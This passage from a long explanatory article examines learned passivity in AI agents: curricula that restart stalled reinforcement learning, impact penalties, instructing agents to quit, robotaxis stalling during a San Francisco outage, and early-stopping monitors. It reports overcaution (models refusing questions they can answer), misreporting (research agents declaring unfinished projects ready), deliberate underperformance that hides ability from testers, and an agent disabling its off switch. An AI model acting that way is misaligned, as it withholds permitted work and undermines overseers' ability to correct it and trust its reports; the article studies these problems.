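| Better-informed copy, light setting | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mixed maths problems | 65.2% | 65.1% |
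| Temporary adapter | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average of 16 scores | 56.1% | 59.9% |

Prefixes produced by far the largest gain. Fixed-length prefixes reached only 36.2%, so adjusting the length seems to matter a lot. Beliaev's final model also solved about 17% of the problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. GRPO may have solved some of these too, since 16 failures don't prove that the original model couldn't solve a problem.

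In the comparison, both methods used the same amount of computation, which was enough for only about 112 steps of GRPO. But GRPO stayed far behind even when Beliaev ran it for about 240 steps, as many as the prefix method.

Most of the skill a model learned from prefixes carried over to whole problems, at least in maths, where the same kinds of steps can occur early and late in a solution. The concern was that a model that always starts in the middle of a solution might learn to finish solutions but not to begin them. Beliaev found that a model trained without the final withdrawal of prefixes still solved 44.8% of the problems unaided.

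Models can also come to depend on hints. When Xia and colleagues removed their penalty, reliance rose steadily during training, and final accuracy without hints was 0.9 points lower for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, however, the model needed fewer hints as training went on. When they updated the model as if it had solved the problems without hints, which might help prevent dependence, average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5% in a test with Qwen3-4B.

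Hints bring modest gains and require extra computation. On Qwen2.5-7B, Liao and colleagues' method took 2.3 times as long as GRPO, though a faster version took 1.2 times as long. Xia and colleagues' method took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per step. These studies gave GRPO the same number of steps but less computation, so they don't show whether hints are the best use of the extra time.

Distillation mainly helped the model solve problems at least once in several attempts. At the light setting, its success rate over eight attempts rose only from 82.3% to 82.7%. A setting ten times as strong raised that rate to as much as 84.0% but lowered single-attempt accuracy to 63.0%. Ding suggests that a small model may struggle to learn several ways of solving a problem at once.

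The adapter raised single-attempt accuracy on all four of Ding's tests. But each of the 16 scores is the highest reached at any point in training, so the average gain may be larger than any single saved version of the model achieved.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Another approach is to learn more from the few successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the success rate, p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) optimizes log p instead, which gives each problem a weight of 1/p. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts 100 times as much as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning, and one it solves half the time counts twice as much. GRPO's weights for these problems are about 10 and 2.

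The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and then divides by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.125 = 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO.

If all eight attempts fail, this method makes no update either. The paper proves that the gradient of log p is an average over *successful* attempts, so without a success, a larger weight has nothing to amplify. In the paper's maze experiment, the researchers first trained the model briefly on examples so that it would sometimes succeed.

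From that starting point, the method did better with four attempts per maze than a simpler method did with 128. It also found at least one correct answer to more of its maths training problems than GRPO did. It may therefore make all-fail groups less common over time, even though it learns nothing from them directly.

### Leaving out the hardest problems

Some training systems skip a problem when every attempt in its group fails, and sample other problems instead. Liao and colleagues object that this biases training toward easier problems, and Ding objects that the model gets no direct training on the hardest ones.

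Skipping a group in which every attempt failed loses little at the time, because its reward would not have changed the model. When Beliaev removed the problems the model couldn't solve and trained it with GRPO on the rest, it reached 30.8%, about the same as when they were included. Removing a problem permanently may still hurt later, because the model might become able to solve it after learning from others but could no longer practise on it.

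Training only on very hard problems isn't a good alternative. Liao and colleagues selected 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B had never solved in an earlier training run. Training on them without hints improved the model only slightly, and its performance then declined, apparently because it overfitted to the few problems it could solve. Training on the same problems with hints improved the model much more.

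### When the reward still favours inaction

The language-model studies here gave 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, with no separate reward for abstaining. They show how to restart stalled learning, but they don't test whether easier tasks can get a model to start trying again after it has learned not to.

If failure carries a penalty, a 50% success rate may be too low to restart learning. In Che and colleagues' example, where a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, a model with enough help to succeed half the time would lose an average of 1.75 points per answer, and training would push it toward abstaining. The help would have to raise its accuracy above 82%, the break-even point, and the model would have to stay above that after the help ended.

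A curriculum also can't make a task worthwhile if even a perfect agent would do worse by trying it than by waiting. In the earlier example with a 10-point goal and a penalty for each step, walking to the goal from more than 68 steps away earns less than waiting. Under a reverse curriculum, the agent would learn to walk at first, but as its starting point moved past that distance, it would learn to stand still again.

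## Is a passive agent a safe agent?

A passive agent can be safe only where doing nothing is harmless. An agent that never sends a payment can't send money to the wrong account, but a driverless car that stops in a junction can hold up a fire engine. It also matters why the agent is passive, because passivity learned through failure has little to do with how dangerous the agent's actions are.

### Inaction as a reference point

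Designers can't list every kind of damage an agent might do. Some safety researchers therefore penalize an agent for changing the world more than it would by doing nothing, and they call such penalties impact measures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract this amount from the agent's reward at each step:

β × d(s, s′)

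Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a moderate β, an agent will walk around a vase in its way, since the detour is short, but it will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, some agents took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have without the agent. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with waiting for just that one step, so waiting never carries a penalty. *Autonomous Alignment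 with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the same baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability as the distance d, meaning the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Suppose a world has 100 states, and an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner, where it stays forever, makes 40 states unreachable, while pushing it sideways makes 5 unreachable. If d counts only whether a state is reachable, the penalties are 0.40β and 0.05β. At β = 10, the difference is 3.5 points, so the agent scores higher by pushing the box sideways even if that requires a detour that reduces its reward by 2 points.

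Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of randomly generated goals:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(no-op)

Qᵢ is the return the agent could get on goal i after the action or after waiting, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three goals are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 after waiting, but 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 after the agent breaks a machine. The changes add up to 0.7, which is 35% of the original total of 2.0. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 0.35, or about 0.23 points.

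The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would allow an agent that is about to be switched off to keep its options open by disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues write that their method "seems to naturally incentivize passivity", which they consider an advantage because a passive agent is easier to correct.

But too strong a penalty stops all useful work. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue the other goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore exactly λ, which leaves the agent with 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never goes to the goal. The simpler of the two main agents left its off switch alone only when λ was above 1.

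Turner and colleagues gave each agent 1 point for completing its task and subtracted 2 for causing a side effect. An agent that does nothing scores 0, which is better than completing the task with a side effect (−1) but worse than completing it without one (1).

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses inaction as a baseline. An agent is detrimental if the world goes worse with it than it would have without it. To measure how much worse, the paper adds a second reference value, for a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. If the world without the agent is worth 100 and the unrelated world is worth 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might leave the world at 99.9, while an agent that leaves it at 20 has undone most of what people had built. An agent whose presence changes nothing scores exactly 100, so it can't be catastrophic.

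### When a pause is cheap

Suppose an agent can either act now or ask the user first. Acting brings a benefit B if it goes well and causes harm H if it goes wrong, which happens with probability p. Asking causes a delay that costs D, after which the agent gets the benefit safely. Asking is better if

D < p × (B + H)

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Suppose the balance is $10,000, a prompt transfer is worth $20 to the user, and the first address is 90% likely to be right. Asking the user is better than sending the money to the first address unless the delay costs more than 0.1 × $10,020, or about $1,000.

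Asking first is better mainly because Bitcoin transfers are irreversible. If the user could undo a mistake for $5, asking would be better only if the delay cost less than $2.50. When an action is permanent and pausing leaves both options open, pausing is often the cheapest precaution.

### Giving agents the option to quit

Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 language models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which another model simulates the tools and is set up to make things go wrong. The users' requests were harmless but left out important information. A separate model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

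The ordinary instructions didn't mention quitting. A second version told the agent it could quit at any time, which raised safety by only 0.17 points on average. A third version told it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to proceed safely. This raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table compares the third version with the ordinary instructions for five of the models.

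| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 0.88 → 1.55 | 1.03 → 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Across the six proprietary models, safety rose by an average of 0.64 points and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The loss of helpfulness is small partly because several of the models rarely quit. GPT-4o, however, lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness.

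This is good evidence that the right instructions can prevent accidents in risky situations. It is weaker evidence about quitting in general, because every task had a hazard built in. The same instructions might make an agent quit many ordinary tasks. An agent that makes no risky tool calls gets the full 3 points for safety, so an agent that quit every task immediately would too.

Some of the benefit also comes from asking rather than quitting. In the Bitcoin task, the agent that "quit" asked the user to confirm the address. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest training agents to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and stopping.

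### When stopping does harm

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe a robot navigating a crowd. Once the situation becomes complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They call this the freezing robot problem and argue that uncertainty about where people will walk contributes little to it.

For example, a robot 60 centimetres wide that faces people walking 50 centimetres apart will find no gap it can use, even if it forecasts their current paths perfectly. A person would get through because the others would make room. The robot also has a safe path, but its model of people excludes that path because it doesn't account for this cooperation. Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates such cooperation.

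A much larger case came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in front of dark traffic lights and others in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Video from that day showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco cited reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

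The cars were following a cautious rule. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A rule that works for one car can fail when a whole fleet follows it. Suppose a company's staff can answer 600 requests an hour. At 500 requests an hour, cars rarely wait long. If a power cut raises the rate to 1,000, the backlog grows by 400 every hour, and a car that asks at the end of the first hour waits 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the Waymo incident looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. He thought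 Waymo should have suspended the service sooner, and asked what would happen if thousands of robotaxis blocked the roads after an earthquake.

The formula for the Bitcoin transfer gives the opposite answer here. Suppose crossing a dark junction carefully carries a one-in-a-million risk of a crash that would do $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1. A car that instead blocks the junction for ten minutes and delays 50 people wastes more than eight hours of their time in total, and the harm is greater if it delays a fire engine.

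Waymo responded by making its cars less passive, with an update that gives them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". During the outage, it also had its cars pull over and park, which left them as inactive as cars stopped in the middle of a junction but blocking far less traffic. It then brought them back to their depots in waves.

Using inaction as a baseline can miss the harm a passive agent does. The stepwise baseline of Krakovna and colleagues compares an action with waiting, so it would not penalize a car for stopping in a junction. Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with a world in which nobody deployed it, and the stopped car makes things worse than they would be in that world.

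The stepwise baseline also doesn't penalize an agent for failing to help. If an agent watches a vase roll off the conveyor belt, its penalty is zero, because waiting would have had the same result. Only the task's own reward can make it step in. In Malenfant's experiments, doing nothing had little downside for one agent but could leave its partner exposed to a danger.

### Why learned passivity is a poor safeguard

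The agents in Bonagiri and colleagues' tests stopped because of something in the situation, such as a second Bitcoin address. An agent that has learned to be passive through failure stops because its attempts went badly during training, which may have nothing to do with danger. Che and colleagues' models, for example, began to refuse easy questions they could still answer correctly.

Learning from failure can also leave the dangerous behaviour in place. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 3, and an agent succeeds at a harmless task 60% of the time and at a harmful one 95% of the time. If the reward doesn't reflect the harm, the agent loses 0.6 points per attempt on average at the harmless task and gains 0.8 at the harmful one. If it learns to treat the two tasks separately, it will give up the harmless one and keep doing the harmful one.

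Learned passivity can also disappear. One of Che and colleagues' models eventually started answering again without any change to the reward. A robot that stands still because its penalties are too high has an incentive to move as soon as an engineer lowers them. Passivity that comes from instructions can be fragile too. In Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of tasks when told it could quit, and 72% when also told the conditions under which it must.

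Tests can also underestimate what a passive model can do. Suppose a model attempts only 20 of 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 18. It scores 1.8%, but it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. It may have picked the easiest tasks, so it might succeed at less than 90% of the rest, but its ability could still be far above 1.8%. If the tasks measure a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, the model would look safe even though it could be dangerous if something made it try.

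Models that attempt a task may still not show their full ability. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had language models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and in some cases told them that good work would have harmful consequences. After the researchers removed refusals, a judge preferred the work done under the harmful condition only 40.5% of the time, when equal quality would have given 50%. For grant abstracts, the figure was 29.9%. This differs from passivity learned from failure, but it creates the same problem for a tester, because the low score understates what the model can do.

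Testers can partly correct for this by removing the option to quit, requiring an answer, or briefly training the model with a reward for trying. If the model's score then rises sharply, its earlier inaction was hiding an ability. If the score doesn't rise, the model may still have abilities that the test failed to bring out.

### The price of stopping early

A stop that responds to the situation can still be a mistake. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a small monitoring model decides whether a coding agent should continue. The monitor checks the run after the fifth tool step and every third step after that. It reads the latest three actions and their results, estimates the chance that the run will fail, and ends the run if that chance is above a threshold.

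They tested it on completed runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, so they knew how each run would have ended. The tasks came from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and part of SWE-bench Pro. The numbers of stopped runs in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 306 | 144 |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 3 | 40 |
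| Failing runs | 119 | 69 |
| Failing runs stopped | 6 | 30 |
| Successes kept | 99.0% | 72.2% |
| Change in cost per solved task | −4.5% | −24.2% |

More than half of the runs that the monitor stopped on Pro would have succeeded, although it looks better there if one considers only cost per solved task. Liang and colleagues had set its threshold using different tasks, so that it would stop at most 5% of successful runs. They suggest that it stopped more of them on Pro partly because successful runs there were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake.

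Their break-even rule explains how losing so many solutions can still lower the cost per solution. Stopping pays if

g > m + r

where g is the share of running costs saved, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of those costs, and r is the share of successes lost. On Pro, r was 0.28, but total spending fell by about 45%, so each remaining solution cost less.

This rule leaves out what a solution is worth to the user. On Verified, running every task to the end cost $28.44. The published figures imply that stopping early saved about $1.55 and lost three solutions, or about 50 cents per lost solution. Unless someone reran the stopped tasks, anyone who valued a working fix at more than 50 cents would have done better to let every run finish. Liang and colleagues warn that early stopping can "silently reduce an agent's success rate".

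The monitor in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reads the agent's internal activity and can stop the agent after any of the first six rounds. The user sets a target for the share of runs that would have succeeded that the monitor should leave running. In the best case, the monitor cut the agent's generated text by 60.2% with a target of 90%, and by 45.0% with a target of 95%. The target has to cover the whole run, because two checks that each keep 98% of successes may together keep only 96%.

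### When does a stop count as safe?

The agent should stop when there is danger and otherwise carry on. A test therefore needs both dangerous and safe tasks, as in the pairs used by Liu and colleagues, or an agent that always quits will pass. It also needs enough of them. Ruan and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 149 successful runs to show with 95% confidence that a monitor keeps 98% of successes, even if it stops none of them, and at least 299 to show that it keeps 99%.

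The agent should also report that it has stopped and why. Sun and colleagues' research agents instead declared unfinished projects ready to write up. But a report is of little use if nobody can respond to it. During the San Francisco power cut, a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

Someone should be able to reverse the stop with little effort. An engineer can restart a coding run with a command, but people had to move more than 60 of the stalled taxis manually. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), the city and Waymo agreed at a later hearing that they relied too much on emergency crews for this.

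Finally, an agent's decision to stop should depend on what is at stake, including what would be lost by stopping. In *Knowing When to Quit*, the threshold for stopping depends on the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model taking over. If no one can take over, stopping is worth much less.

The stakes also determine what an agent should do when it is unsure. Ruan and colleagues' monitor lets the agent continue if there is too little evidence to set a reliable threshold, since stopping it by mistake would throw away a success. Waymo's cars wait when unsure because a wrong move could cause a crash. Sometimes neither waiting nor carrying on with the task is a safe default. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that such a default is hard to define without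 tying it to a particular task.
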